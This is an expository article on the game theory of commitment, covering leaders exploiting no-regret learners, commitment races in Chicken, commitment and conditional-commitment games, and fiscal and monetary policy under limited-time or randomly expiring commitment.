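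If the follower in the 2×2 game is a learner with low external regret, the leader can get close to the Stackelberg value by always playing the same mixture. Deng and colleagues proved this for games in general, provided the follower has no redundant actions. When q is above one half, each play of Left earns the follower 2q − 1 less on average than its other action would, so it cannot play Left often without building up regret. If the follower uses EXP3, whose regret is at most about 3.1√T, the leader can guarantee an average payoff of 3.15 over 10,000 rounds by setting q near 0.68, and 3.39 over a million rounds by setting q near 0.56. A longer commitment again lets the leader keep q closer to one half.

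### Beating the Stackelberg value

The Stackelberg value is the most that a leader can get by committing permanently to one mixture. Deng and colleagues give a game in which the leader gets more from two temporary commitments. The version below uses slightly simpler numbers.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would like to play Bottom against Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the follower prefers Middle, and the leader loses 2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

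Suppose the follower plays whichever action would have earned the most over the whole game so far. Fictitious play does this, and EXP3 and many other learning algorithms do it approximately. The leader plays Top for the first 500 of 1,000 rounds and Bottom for the last 500.

While the leader plays Top, the follower plays Left, whose total rises to 50. Middle's total falls to −500 and Right's stays at 0. When the leader switches to Bottom, Left loses 1 a round, so after 50 more rounds the follower changes to Right. Middle is now the follower's best response, but its total is so low that it does not catch up until the last round. The leader earns 2 in each of 450 rounds, for a total of 900, and its Stackelberg regret is −900.

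The follower ends with a total of 0, and no fixed action would have earned more, so its external regret is zero. But it would have earned 450 more by playing Middle every time it played Right. Swap regret measures this kind of mistake by comparing the follower's total with what it would have earned by consistently replacing each of its actions with another.

Deng and colleagues proved that a leader cannot beat the Stackelberg value by an amount that grows linearly with the number of rounds if the follower has sublinear swap regret. The same limit holds against a follower with sublinear external regret in constant-sum games. It also holds when such a follower has only two actions, because low external regret then ensures low swap regret. In the 2×2 game, the leader therefore cannot average more than 3.5 in the long run against a no-regret follower. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian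 Games* (2022) shows that, conversely, for any algorithm without low swap regret, there is a game in which a leader can beat the Stackelberg value by a linear amount.

This protection has limits. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the leader's advantage may disappear very slowly, and that followers need stronger guarantees when they have private types or each round has several moves. Keeping swap regret low can also reduce the follower's own payoff. According to *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), in some games a player facing a no-swap-regret learner does at least as well with an algorithm that controls only external regret.

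With more than one follower, the leader may not reach the Stackelberg value. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret followers in which the leader earns strictly less. The leader can instead guarantee the value of a different game, in which the followers may coordinate their responses to the leader's commitment through a shared signal.

### When the leader lacks information or computing power

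The plan to play Top and then Bottom relies on the leader knowing the follower's payoffs and roughly how the follower learns. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, show that a leader without this knowledge may not get even the Stackelberg value. They construct two games that differ only in the follower's payoffs. For any algorithm the leader uses, there is a no-regret follower against whom the leader's Stackelberg regret is sublinear in one game and linear in the other. A no-regret follower can still make a sublinear number of mistakes that lower its payoff, and it can use them to hide which game it is playing.

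Narrower assumptions about the follower restore the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues show that if the leader can estimate the follower's payoffs in a sublinear number of rounds, it can achieve sublinear Stackelberg regret by committing for the rest of the game to a mixture with a safety margin. They show how to make this estimate for a follower that has two actions and improves its payoff at every step, and for one that uses a known form of gradient learning with known step sizes. They also cite an earlier result that a leader can steer a follower that has low regret over every stretch of the game and so cannot postpone its response to a new commitment until the end.

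Even a leader who knows everything may be unable to compute its best plan. A follower who goes by past totals keeps one running total for each of its N actions, and the leader's plan lists mixed strategies and the share of the game for which it commits to each. Deng and colleagues conjectured that the best plan needs at most N such commitments, or a repeating cycle of at most N. Each repetition may be longer than the last by a constant factor, so the phases of the best plan would grow.

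Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a plan for the leader that comes within a certain fixed loss per round of the best sequence of actions. This holds even if the algorithm may mix actions and the benchmark may not. The result covers every fixed, deterministic follower who gives little probability to actions whose total payoffs have fallen far behind, provided the follower does so quickly enough. An earlier result covered only followers who use multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm.

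The proof encodes the hard problem of finding a large set of points in a network, no two of which are connected. The leader must spend rounds making a point profitable before it can collect the reward, and preparing two connected points limits what it can collect. The games in the proof grow with the number of rounds, so the theorem does not show that small games like the one above are hard.

The best permanent commitment is much easier to find when the leader faces a single follower and knows its payoffs. The leader then has to solve only one linear program for each of the follower's actions, which computers can do efficiently. The Stackelberg value is therefore a benchmark that the leader can calculate and often reach, although a better plan may exist.

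In zero-sum games, the leader can do nearly as well without committing. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that if the leader can predict the follower's mixed strategy in each round and plays the best response to it, the leader's total payoff falls short of the best possible plan's by no more than the follower's regret bound.

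## When both players can bind themselves

A leader gains from commitment because the follower is still free to respond. If both players have a commitment device, each wants to bind itself while the other is still free. This creates a commitment race, in which both may bind themselves before they have learned enough to choose well.

The usual example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can yield or hold out. Suppose both get 3 if both yield and 0 if neither does. If only one yields, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has committed to holding out, and the other then does best to yield. If both throw away their wheels at the same moment, they crash and both get 0.

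### What an expiry date does to the race

Demski did not think expiry dates solve this problem. The concern in the exchange under Finnveden's post was "superrationality", the idea that players who reason alike can expect to choose alike, and can therefore cooperate. Demski had a little hope for a scheme with neither a race nor an arbitrary cutoff, but was pessimistic overall.

Nobody in the exchange worked through an example, but the game of Chicken supports Demski's point. Suppose each player can bind itself to hold out for L rounds, and a player who has not bound itself yields. Over those rounds, each player gets 3L if neither binds. If only one binds, it gets 4L and the other gets L. If both bind, they get nothing. These are the original payoffs multiplied by L, so the decision whether to bind is itself a game of Chicken, and a shorter limit lowers the stakes without changing the incentives.

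If neither player can tell whether the other will bind, each binds with probability ½ in the symmetric equilibrium. Binding then earns ½ × 4L = 2L on average, and staying free earns ½ × 3L + ½ × L = 2L. Both bind one time in four. If they race again whenever the bindings expire, a game of 1,000 rounds goes as follows.

| Length of binding | Loss to each from one clash | Average total for each player | Standard deviation |
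|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2,000 | 50 |
| 10 | 30 | 2,000 | 158 |
| 100 | 300 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,581 |

The time limit makes a ruinous total much less likely, but the average stays at 2 a round, compared with 3 if both players yield. It can raise the average only if the players behave differently after a clash. If one clash persuades both to stop binding themselves, each loses 3L once. But a player might equally conclude that it should bind itself sooner next time.

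Regret measures only part of this loss. If the other player would have bound itself in any case, a player who held out against it could have earned L by yielding, so its policy regret is L. Neither player could have recovered the remaining 2L alone.

A player can make binding first unprofitable for its opponent by sometimes refusing to yield. If it yields to a committed opponent with probability just under ¾, the opponent expects just under 4 × ¾ = 3 a round, less than when both yield. But once the opponent has bound itself, refusing sometimes lowers the player's own average from 1 to about ¾, so it would rather yield every time. The policy deters the opponent only if the player has settled on it beforehand and the opponent knows this, so it is itself a commitment. Two players with different ideas of a fair outcome could still clash.

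*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence, originally argued that a party can resist such pressure by committing before it simulates the other. An update three days later reports a potentially fatal flaw. The post now claims only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

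Kosoy and Demski also disagreed about what to expect of good agents in such games. Kosoy thought it more reasonable to expect a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, than a Pareto optimum, in which no player can do better without another doing worse. Demski saw no reason why agents using the same algorithm shouldn't reach a Pareto optimum, and knew of a learning strategy for repeated games that reaches one when it plays copies of itself, though it learns slowly and others can exploit it. Neither standard determines who should yield in Chicken, because the two outcomes in which only one player yields are each a Nash equilibrium and a Pareto optimum.

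### Giving up options before the game

Some commitments by both players help both of them. In *Commitment games*, Renou (2009) studies two-stage games. The players first choose simultaneously which of their strategies to keep. They then see what everyone has kept and play the game with those strategies.

Deleting defection in advance doesn't lead to cooperation in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, since a player who does so gets 0 while the other defects and gets 5. It can work if only one player is tempted to defect. In an example from *Commitment games revisited* (Ishii, 2022), the first player always does better by defecting, while the second prefers to match the first player's choice. Without commitment, both defect and get 1 each. If the first player deletes defection, the second cooperates and they get 2 each.

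Renou showed that players in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds can achieve efficient play by deleting whole plans for the repeated game, even though the single round does not meet the conditions of Benoît and Krishna's theorem on finitely repeated games. Roughly, that theorem requires each player to have a single-round equilibrium that gives it more than the worst payoff the others can force on it. Players can then use those equilibria as rewards in the final rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only single-round equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player exactly that worst payoff, 1.

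A ten-round game with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows how restriction can replace the missing reward. Each player keeps only two plans. The "full" plan cooperates unless the other player defects, and then defects for the rest of the game. The "short" plan does the same but always defects in the last three rounds.

If both players restrict themselves in this way and follow the full plan, each gets 30. Switching to the short plan would give a player 21 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 28. If one player instead commits to defecting only in round 10, the other would get 27 from the full plan and 28 from the short one, so it defects from round 8 and the first player ends with 23. A player who keeps all its options gets at most 26, by starting to defect in round 7, one round before the short plan does. With deterministic plans, neither player can gain by restricting itself differently. The short plan is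 a credible punishment because a player gets more by using it when the other is going to cheat. It also creates a worse equilibrium, in which both players follow the short plan and get 24.

The example depends on the players restricting themselves at the same time. A player who could bind first might commit to defecting for five rounds and then cooperating for five, but defecting permanently if the opponent ever defects. An unrestricted opponent does best by cooperating until the last round and then defecting, which gives the first player 37 and the opponent 17. Against an opponent already restricted to the full and short plans, the same commitment earns the player only 14.

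The general theorem is from García-Jurado, Méndez-Naya and Patrone (2000), in *Unilateral commitments in finitely repeated games*. As Briata (2010) explains in *Unilateral Commitments*, it assumes that any number of players make their restrictions simultaneously and publicly, that the restrictions are binding, and that the game that follows has enough rounds. Then any outcome that every player strictly prefers to its minimax outcome (the worst that the others can force on it) can be supported by a Nash equilibrium without randomising. A Nash equilibrium may rely on threats that a player would not want to carry out, but Briata cites a 1998 result for the Prisoner's Dilemma that avoids this problem. If the game is long enough, both players can cooperate in every round after the restrictions in a subgame perfect equilibrium, where each player's plan is still a best reply after any history.

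The number of times players may restrict themselves can also matter. Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2009), in *Bilateral commitment*, found that the length of the commitment process does not affect what players can achieve. According to Briata, their players choose from continuous ranges, such as quantities. Ishii shows that the result fails when players have finitely many actions. In one of his games, a single round of non-random restrictions can give each player a payoff of at most 2, while four rounds can give them 9 and 10. The first player gives up its most tempting action, the second responds by giving up two actions, and each step makes the next one safe.

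### Commitments that depend on the other's commitment

A player can also bind itself to a rule that responds to the other player's binding. Two such rules can easily contradict each other. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each promise to undercut any competitor by $50, and no pair of prices can satisfy both promises. They solve this by having each player's commitment device respond to the other player's device instead of to the action that device produces. A shop's newspaper advertisement, for example, would have to set a price for every advertisement a competitor might place.

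One example is a divorce in which each side may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. If the payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than any alternative, and two flexible lawyers cooperate. This works like tit-for-tat within a single round. The commitment doesn't have to last beyond that round because the punishment is immediate.

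Their theorem covers any two-player game with finitely many actions. There is a single set of voluntary devices whose equilibria give every pair of average payoffs reachable by a joint lottery over outcomes, provided each player gets at least its minimax payoff. In the proof, each player submits a description of a lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two descriptions match, the devices add the numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw the outcome. A player who picks its number at random makes the fractional part random whatever the other picks, so neither can rig the draw. If the descriptions differ, both play their fallback actions. A player who doesn't want to commit can submit a blank description.

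In Chicken, the minimax payoff is 1, so both players can submit "we both yield", with holding out as the fallback, and get 3 each. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the opponent then holds out. The theorem also covers outcomes where one player gets 4 and the other gets 1, and even a lottery in which they crash two times in three and get 1 each on average. If one player submits the equal contract and the other submits one that favours their own side, the descriptions don't match and both hold out, as in the race.

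Kalai and colleagues recognise that so many equilibria create a coordination problem. They think it fairly likely that players who can talk beforehand will sign the same contract, even if the talk is not binding. The devices must also be able to recognise each other. Kalai and colleagues leave for later work both partly observable commitments and commitments that build up over time. A player still wins 4 if it binds itself to hold out before the other has chosen a device.

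The general proof needs infinitely many devices, but finitely many are enough if the lotteries use only probabilities that are multiples of 1/n. The theorem extends to more players if the players punishing a deviation can coordinate their actions. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends it to players with private information, provided the outcomes also give them no reason to misreport what they know.

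### Taking turns

Players can avoid binding at the same moment by taking turns. In *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly*, Maskin and Tirole (1988) studied two firms that do this. One chooses its output or price in odd periods and the other in even periods, and each choice stands for two periods. When a firm moves, it therefore knows what its rival will do in that period, and its own choice will still be in force when the rival responds. Maskin and Tirole looked for Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm responds only to the rival's current choice.

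If two identical firms set prices once and simultaneously, competition drives the price down to cost. Maskin and Tirole found that when patient firms take turns setting prices, they keep prices above cost on average. In some equilibria, the price stays constant because a cut would start a price war. In others, the firms undercut each other step by step until one raises its price and the cycle begins again.

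The two-period binding can also help players leave a bad convention. In the earlier game, both players get 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B and 0 if their choices differ. If they always move simultaneously, they can stay at B forever, because a player who switches alone gets 0. If they alternate, a player who switches to A gets 0 for one round, and then the other player, facing a fixed A, also switches. Switching is worth 2γ/(1−γ) and staying is worth 1/(1−γ), so a player will switch if the discount factor γ is above 1/2.

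Chicken turns out worse. In one equilibrium, one player always holds out and the other always yields. There is also a symmetric one, in which a player facing a yielding opponent holds out, and a player facing an opponent who is holding out yields with some probability q. Yielding then leads to 1 a round, worth V = 1/(1−γ) in total. Holding out earns 0 now. With probability q the opponent gives way on its next turn, and the player gets 4 in each of the following two rounds. For the player to be willing to do either,

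V = 4γq + 4γ²q + γ²V,

which gives q = 1/(4γ) whenever γ is at least ¼. Very patient players therefore yield only about a quarter of the time. They clash in about 60 per cent of all rounds and average 1 each, half of what they get in the symmetric equilibrium with simultaneous moves. The opponent's commitment has only one more round to run, so a patient player will often sit it out.

### Learners who may announce their moves

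Airiau and Sen (2006), in *Learning to Commit in Repeated Games*, tested one-round commitments on learning algorithms. At the start of each round, each player says whether it wants to commit to an action. If only one does, the other sees the action before choosing its own. If both do, a random draw decides which of them commits, so they can never commit to conflicting actions. If neither does, they move simultaneously.

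The players used WoLF-PHC, an algorithm that gradually raises the probability of choosing better actions and learns faster when it is doing badly. Each player knew its own payoffs and saw the other's actions, but didn't know the other's payoffs. Airiau and Sen assumed that a player always gives its best immediate reply to a commitment.

They first ran all 57 structurally different two-player, two-action games in which the players rank the four outcomes from 1 to 4 and have no shared favourite. Each game lasted 10,000 rounds, and they averaged the results over 40 runs. Commitment made both players better off in five games. In nine others it led to a different equilibrium that was not better for both. In one of those five games, the only equilibrium gives the players 2 and 3. If the first player commits to its other action, the second player's best reply gives them 3 and 4. In Battle of the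 Sexes, where a couple want to go out together but prefer different places, the random draw lets them take turns at getting their way. Each averages 3.5, compared with 2.5 if they choose independently at random.

Airiau and Sen treated the ranks as payoffs, which matters in Chicken. Each player gets 3 if both yield, and a player who yields alone gets 2. Two players who both try to commit to holding out then average (4 + 2)/2 = 3, the same as if both yielded. If yielding alone were worth 1, they would average only 2.5.

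They also generated 1,000 random games for each of three sizes, with 3, 5 and 7 actions per player and payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They scored each result by taking the area of the set of possible average payoffs that would make at least one player better off and neither worse off, and dividing it by the corresponding area for the minimax outcome. A score of 0 means that no such improvement is left. The average score was at most 10 per cent with commitment and about three times as high without it. The score measures how well the two players do jointly, so a player can lose from the protocol even when the score improves.

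In two of the 57 games, the learners with commitment missed a Pareto optimum. In one, their commitments conflicted, and they averaged 2.5 and 3 when another outcome would have given them 4 and 3. The other was the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If both players offered to commit to cooperation, the random draw would pick one of them each round and the other would defect, so each would average 2.5. That is better than the 2 from mutual defection, but a player who stopped offering would get 4 every round. Airiau and Sen concluded that players need to look beyond their best immediate reply, and planned to have each learner estimate the other's preferences.

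## Governments that commit for a fixed number of years

Each taxpayer is too small to gain anything by committing, so a government and its taxpayers do not race to commit. The government is a leader with millions of followers, and its difficulty is keeping its own promises. Economists who study tax plans usually assume either that a government can bind all its successors forever or that it can bind none of them. Clymo and Lanteri (2019), in *Fiscal Policy with Limited-Time Commitment*, calculated what happens in between, when governments can commit for one, two or three years.

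### Why a government breaks a good promise

Suppose a household can invest k units at a cost of k²/2. It gets k back next year, and the government taxes this at a rate τ. The household does best to invest 1 − τ. The government wants only what is best for households, but each unit of revenue pays for public services worth 1.5 units to them. (A single household ignores its own effect on those services because it is one of millions.)

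| | Tax that households expect | Tax that the government charges | Investment | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government keeps its promise | 25% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| The government breaks its promise | 25% | 100% | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Households see this coming | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The best tax to promise is 25 per cent. A lower tax would raise too little revenue, and a higher one would discourage too much investment. But once households have invested, the tax can't discourage them. The government can then take everything and spend it on services that households value more than the money, so households who foresee this invest nothing.

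Unlike Strotz's consumer, this government would break its promise even with a constant discount rate, because keeping the promise brings no further benefit once it has encouraged investment.

### Promises that roll forward

In Clymo and Lanteri's scheme with L years of commitment, the government in year t cannot change policy for years t to t + L − 1, and it chooses policy for year t + L. If L is 3, the government in year 10 inherits the taxes for years 10, 11 and 12 and chooses the tax for year 13. The government in year 11 chooses the tax for year 14. If L is 0, each government chooses only the current year's tax, so there is no commitment.

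Real budgets work somewhat like this. Euro-area governments publish their budget plans for the following year, and in 2005 Germany announced a rise in value-added tax that took effect in 2007.

Each promise lasts a limited time, but households always know the taxes for the same number of years ahead, unlike under a single plan that runs out all at once. In the example above, a government with one year of commitment sets next year's tax before households invest. It therefore chooses 25 per cent every year, and welfare is always 0.56. If the government instead fixes taxes for three years at a time and writes the next plan only when the old one has ended, households have to invest in the last year of each plan before they know next year's tax. They expect the new plan to take everything, so they invest nothing. Average welfare falls to two thirds of 0.56, or about 0.38, so the three-year plan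 is worse than a one-year promise renewed every year.

In Poland and Hutter's experiments, a learner whose planning horizon moved forward every round did worse than one whose plans shared an end date. The learner with the moving horizon could drop each plan as soon as it made the next. Here the moving horizon helps because every government has to carry out what its predecessors chose.

### When a few years are as good as for ever

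In the example, one year of commitment does as well as full commitment, because households care only about next year's tax. Clymo and Lanteri worked out a general condition for this. They call a variable "problematic" if its future value affects what people do today. Next year's tax is one example, and next year's consumption is often another. Two things must then be true for some finite L:

1. The economy's present state and the policies already fixed for the next L years determine all the problematic variables that earlier decisions relied on.
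2. Once the government has also chosen the policy for year t + L, the rest of this year's economy does not depend on what later governments will do.

When both hold, no government can undo anything that households were counting on. A government that chooses policy L years ahead is in effect choosing the problematic variables itself, so it has no reason to depart from the plan a fully committed government would have made. Clymo and Lanteri (2016), in an earlier version of *Fiscal Policy with Limited-Time Commitment*, called this result a "chain of commitment". For the chain to start, either the first L years of policy must already match the full-commitment plan or the first government must be allowed to choose them too. After that, the length of each government's time in office doesn't matter.

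A one-year commitment is enough in a well-known model by Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey, in which the government taxes labour and sells one-year bonds, and nobody can store goods or invest. People pay more for a bond if they expect to consume little when it matures, because the repayment is then worth more to them. The government therefore gains by planning low consumption for next year when it sells the bonds, and by changing the plan once they are sold.

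A small version shows why a year's commitment stops this. Suppose that one unit of labour makes one unit of goods, that households value consumption c at log c, and that working l units costs them l²/2. They work until the cost of a little more work, l, equals what it brings them, (1 − τ)/c. Since output is either private consumption or government spending g, l equals c + g, and therefore

c(c + g) = 1 − τ.

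If the tax is 25 per cent and spending is 0.25, consumption must be 0.75, whatever anyone plans for later years. A government that fixes next year's tax and spending therefore also fixes next year's consumption, and with it the value of the bonds.

If the bonds last ten years, their price depends on consumption ten years ahead, and the government needs ten years of commitment. Lucas and Stokey proposed a different remedy, in which the government chooses the maturities of its debt so that its successors gain nothing by changing the plan. In *Optimal Fiscal Policy without Commitment*, Debortoli, Nunes and Yared (2019) showed that this does not always work. The best plan may require a later government to set a tax so high that a lower one would raise more revenue, and that government may refuse.

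No finite L is enough once households can invest and the government can borrow freely. Both can then move resources from one year to another, so a tax change thirty years away affects how much people save and work today. Clymo and Lanteri show the problem by counting equations and unknowns. With this year's taxes and spending fixed, there are four equations and six unknowns: consumption and hours of work this year, and capital, debt, consumption and hours next year. A second year of commitment adds one useful equation, which makes five. Every further equation brings at least one new unknown, so there are always more unknowns than equations.

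Under a balanced-budget rule, one year of commitment again reproduces the full-commitment plan. If the government must pay for each year's spending out of that year's taxes, and fixes spending and all tax rates a year ahead, only one level of hours worked brings in the required revenue. Those hours then determine consumption. If the budget has to balance only every five years, the government needs five years of commitment. The full-commitment plan is subject to the same rule, so the comparison leaves out anything the government could have gained by borrowing.

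The outcome also depends on what the government commits to. Clymo and Lanteri discuss an earlier model in which governments fix the tax on capital a year ahead but can change the tax on labour at any time, and capital taxes are high on average. If governments fix both taxes a year ahead, the capital tax falls to zero in the long run, as it does under full commitment.

### What each year of commitment is worth

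Clymo and Lanteri calibrated a model to the United States economy to measure the value of limited commitment when it falls short of full commitment. Households work fixed hours, invest, and value both private consumption and public services. The government can pay for services only by taxing income from capital, and it must balance its budget every year. It commits to future spending, which then determines the tax needed to balance the budget. No finite L reproduces full commitment in this model, although two years of commitment would if the government could fix the tax and spending separately.

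These results are welfare comparisons, not regret bounds. They describe one model with one set of parameters, whereas a regret bound covers every environment in a class. The government knows how the economy works and how households will respond to every tax, so it has nothing to learn, and a long commitment carries none of the risk of early mistakes that worried Demski. The loss from too little commitment also stays the same year after year, while regret per round shrinks when total regret is sublinear.

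The table compares economies after they have settled into their long-run behavior. The welfare loss is the share of consumption that a household under full commitment would permanently give up to avoid living in the economy being compared.

| Years of commitment | Output (full commitment = 100) | Tax on capital income | Welfare loss | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | 79.0% | 9.3% | 0 |
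| 1 | 90.4 | 76.4% | 5.8% | 38% |
| 2 | 92.6 | 73.7% | 4.4% | 53% |
| 3 | 94.4 | 72.4% | 3.1% | 67% |
| Full | 100 | 67.4% | 0 | 100% |

(The tax rates are much higher than real ones because the government has nothing else to tax.)

The first year of commitment recovers more than a third of the loss, and three years recover two thirds. The third year adds only about 37 per cent as much as the first. Next year's tax directly reduces the return on what households invest today, so it matters most to them. Later taxes affect today's investment only through next year's consumption, and this effect weakens the later the tax is.

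A country that introduced commitment would gain less than the difference between two rows of the table, because it would first have to build up the extra capital. Clymo and Lanteri simulated an unexpected constitutional reform that requires governments in a country with no commitment to fix spending a year ahead. The reform is worth about 1.8 per cent of consumption in every future year, roughly half the 3.5-point gap between the first two rows. Governments first cut taxes and spending below their new long-run levels to speed up investment, then expand services again as the economy grows.

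### Promises made before the facts are in

Clymo and Lanteri then add uncertainty by letting the value of public services change at random between a high and a low level, as it might when a country faces a new threat or a pandemic. A government with one year of commitment can promise a single level of spending for next year, which is an unconditional promise. It can also make a conditional promise, with one level of spending if the value of services turns out to be high and another if it turns out to be low.

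When there are shocks, only conditional promises can exactly reproduce full commitment, because the best plan responds to the shocks. But such promises may be hard to make in practice. If governments are committed only because legislation takes time, they can't adjust spending at the last moment, even in a way they had planned.

Whether promises were conditional made very little difference when shocks resembled those in American data from 1960 to 2017. The welfare loss relative to full commitment was 10.4 per cent with no commitment, 6.9 per cent with unconditional promises and 7.0 per cent with conditional ones. In this calibration, the value of services has only a 2.6 per cent chance of changing in any year, so it changes about once in 38 years. A government that makes unconditional promises responds to each change a year late, but changes are so rare that the delay does little harm.

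Clymo and Lanteri also tried shocks that are independent from year to year. The government then can't use what it knows this year to predict next year's shock, so its unconditional promise is always the same. Conditional promises were better than unconditional ones by about 1 per cent of permanent consumption.

These calculations use a one-year commitment. A longer unconditional promise would be based on older information. If the value of services has a 2.6 per cent chance of changing each year, the probability that it equals its starting value is 97 per cent after one year, 93 per cent after three, and 79 per cent after ten. Since most of the gain from commitment comes in the first few years, a government that can't make conditional promises has a reason to keep its promises short.

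A government could also make promises that it can break at a cost. In *Capital and Labor Taxes with Costly State Contingency*, Lanteri, Clymo and Villa (2021) studied governments that announce next year's taxes unconditionally and bear a cost that rises with the distance between the announced tax and the actual one. They chose the size of the cost so that taxes in the model vary about as much as American taxes do. The capital tax then averages about 8 per cent, whereas without the cost, governments would be tempted to take almost everything. Each government announces a tax that differs from its honest forecast, in order to influence what its successor will do.

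Barthélemy and Mengus (2022), in *Time-Consistent Implementation in Macroeconomic Games*, likewise measure commitment by the cost of breaking a rule instead of by its length. They ask how high the cost must be to rule out bad outcomes that happen only because people expect them. For example, banks may take too many risks because they expect a rescue, and the government may then have to rescue them. If the situation arises only once, even a tiny cost can be enough, because the government can commit to a rescue slightly smaller than the banks expect. In repeated games, the cost has to be higher. But in a repeated model of inflation, once the cost is large enough to leave only one equilibrium, raising it further makes the government worse off. A good reputation is worth protecting only if losing it would lead to a worse equilibrium, and here there is no other equilibrium.

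### Commitments that end at random

Most earlier work on partial commitment used random limits on how long a commitment lasted. In *Models of Policy under Stochastic Replanning*, Roberds (1986) considered a series of administrations that replace one another at random. Each administration plans for the whole future, but its plan lasts only as long as it stays in power.

Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, applied this idea to central banks. When a shock pushes up prices, a central bank does best to promise a mild recession that will outlast the shock. Firms raise their prices less now if they expect weak demand later, so the bank can hold inflation down without a severe recession. But once the shock has passed, the bank would rather end the recession early. In the model, a new central banker takes over each quarter with probability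 α, drops the old promises and makes the best new plan, so a plan lasts 1/α quarters on average. Firms know α and discount the bank's promises accordingly.

Fairly short commitments brought most of the benefit. Plans that lasted six quarters on average achieved 75 per cent of the gain from full commitment, and plans that lasted fourteen quarters achieved 90 per cent. These results assume that stable output matters much less than stable inflation. When the two matter equally, plans need to last nineteen quarters to achieve 75 per cent.

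*Loose Commitment*, by Debortoli and Nunes, reports a much less encouraging result for tax policy. It models a government that taxes capital and labour and balances its budget every year. Each year, the government keeps its promises with probability π. Otherwise, the same government or a new one makes a fresh plan. This happens after 1/(1 − π) years on average.

| Chance of keeping promises each year (π) | Average time before a new plan | Average tax on capital |
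|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | 0 |
| 0.75 | 4 years | 13.1% |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 16.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.3 years | 17.8% |
| 0 | 1 year | 18.7% |

Even when plans last four years on average, the capital tax is more than two thirds of what it would be with no commitment. Full commitment is worth 3.65 per cent of consumption in this model, and a 25 per cent chance of keeping promises (π = 0.25) achieves only 13 per cent of that. Most of the gain comes when π is already high. In terms of average duration, however, the first extra years add the most, as they do with a fixed limit. Both are true because raising π from 0 to 0.5 adds one year to the average duration, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 adds two.

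Clymo and Lanteri proved that in a model of this kind, a fixed one-year rolling commitment to both taxes and spending reproduces the full-commitment plan, with a long-run capital tax of zero. By contrast, a random commitment that lasts four times as long on average leaves the tax at 13 per cent.

The reason is that the two schemes protect different years. With π at 0.75, a promise about next year's tax fails one time in four, while a promise about the tax five years ahead still has a 24 per cent chance of surviving. One year of rolling commitment makes next year's tax certain but gives no protection beyond that. Households deciding how much to invest care most about next year, so they value certainty about that year more than a partial guarantee about every year. Under random expiry, every new plan also begins with a year in which the government has no earlier promises to keep, so it raises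 the tax on existing capital and cuts the tax on labour. Under the rolling scheme, only the first government has such a year.

The models differ too much to compare their welfare figures meaningfully. In the calibrated model with a fixed limit, for instance, the government could tax only capital. Comparing capital taxes is safer because it concerns the same kind of problem. Random expiry also changes the outcome in the Lucas and Stokey model. Under full commitment, and so under one year of rolling commitment, the government's long-run debt depends on its initial debt. When commitments end at random after one year on average, debt settles at the same level regardless of its initial level.

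A small chance of a broken promise can matter a lot in other tax problems. *Optimal Dynamic Nonlinear Income Taxation under Loose Commitment* examines a government that wants to redistribute income but may not be able to keep its promises about future taxes. In the paper's simulations, the government has to subsidise highly skilled people in the short run unless the chance that it can commit is above 98 per cent.

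It is not clear why random commitments work so much better for central banks than for tax authorities. A moderately reliable central bank already gets most of the benefit of commitment, while a moderately reliable tax authority gets little of it. Debortoli and Nunes changed the monetary model's time period from a quarter to a year, and made current inflation depend partly on past inflation, so that inflation under one central banker would affect inflation under the next. Neither change removed much of the difference. They suggest that the difference may be real and may help explain why governments have done far more since the 1970s to bind their central banks than to bind themselves on taxes.
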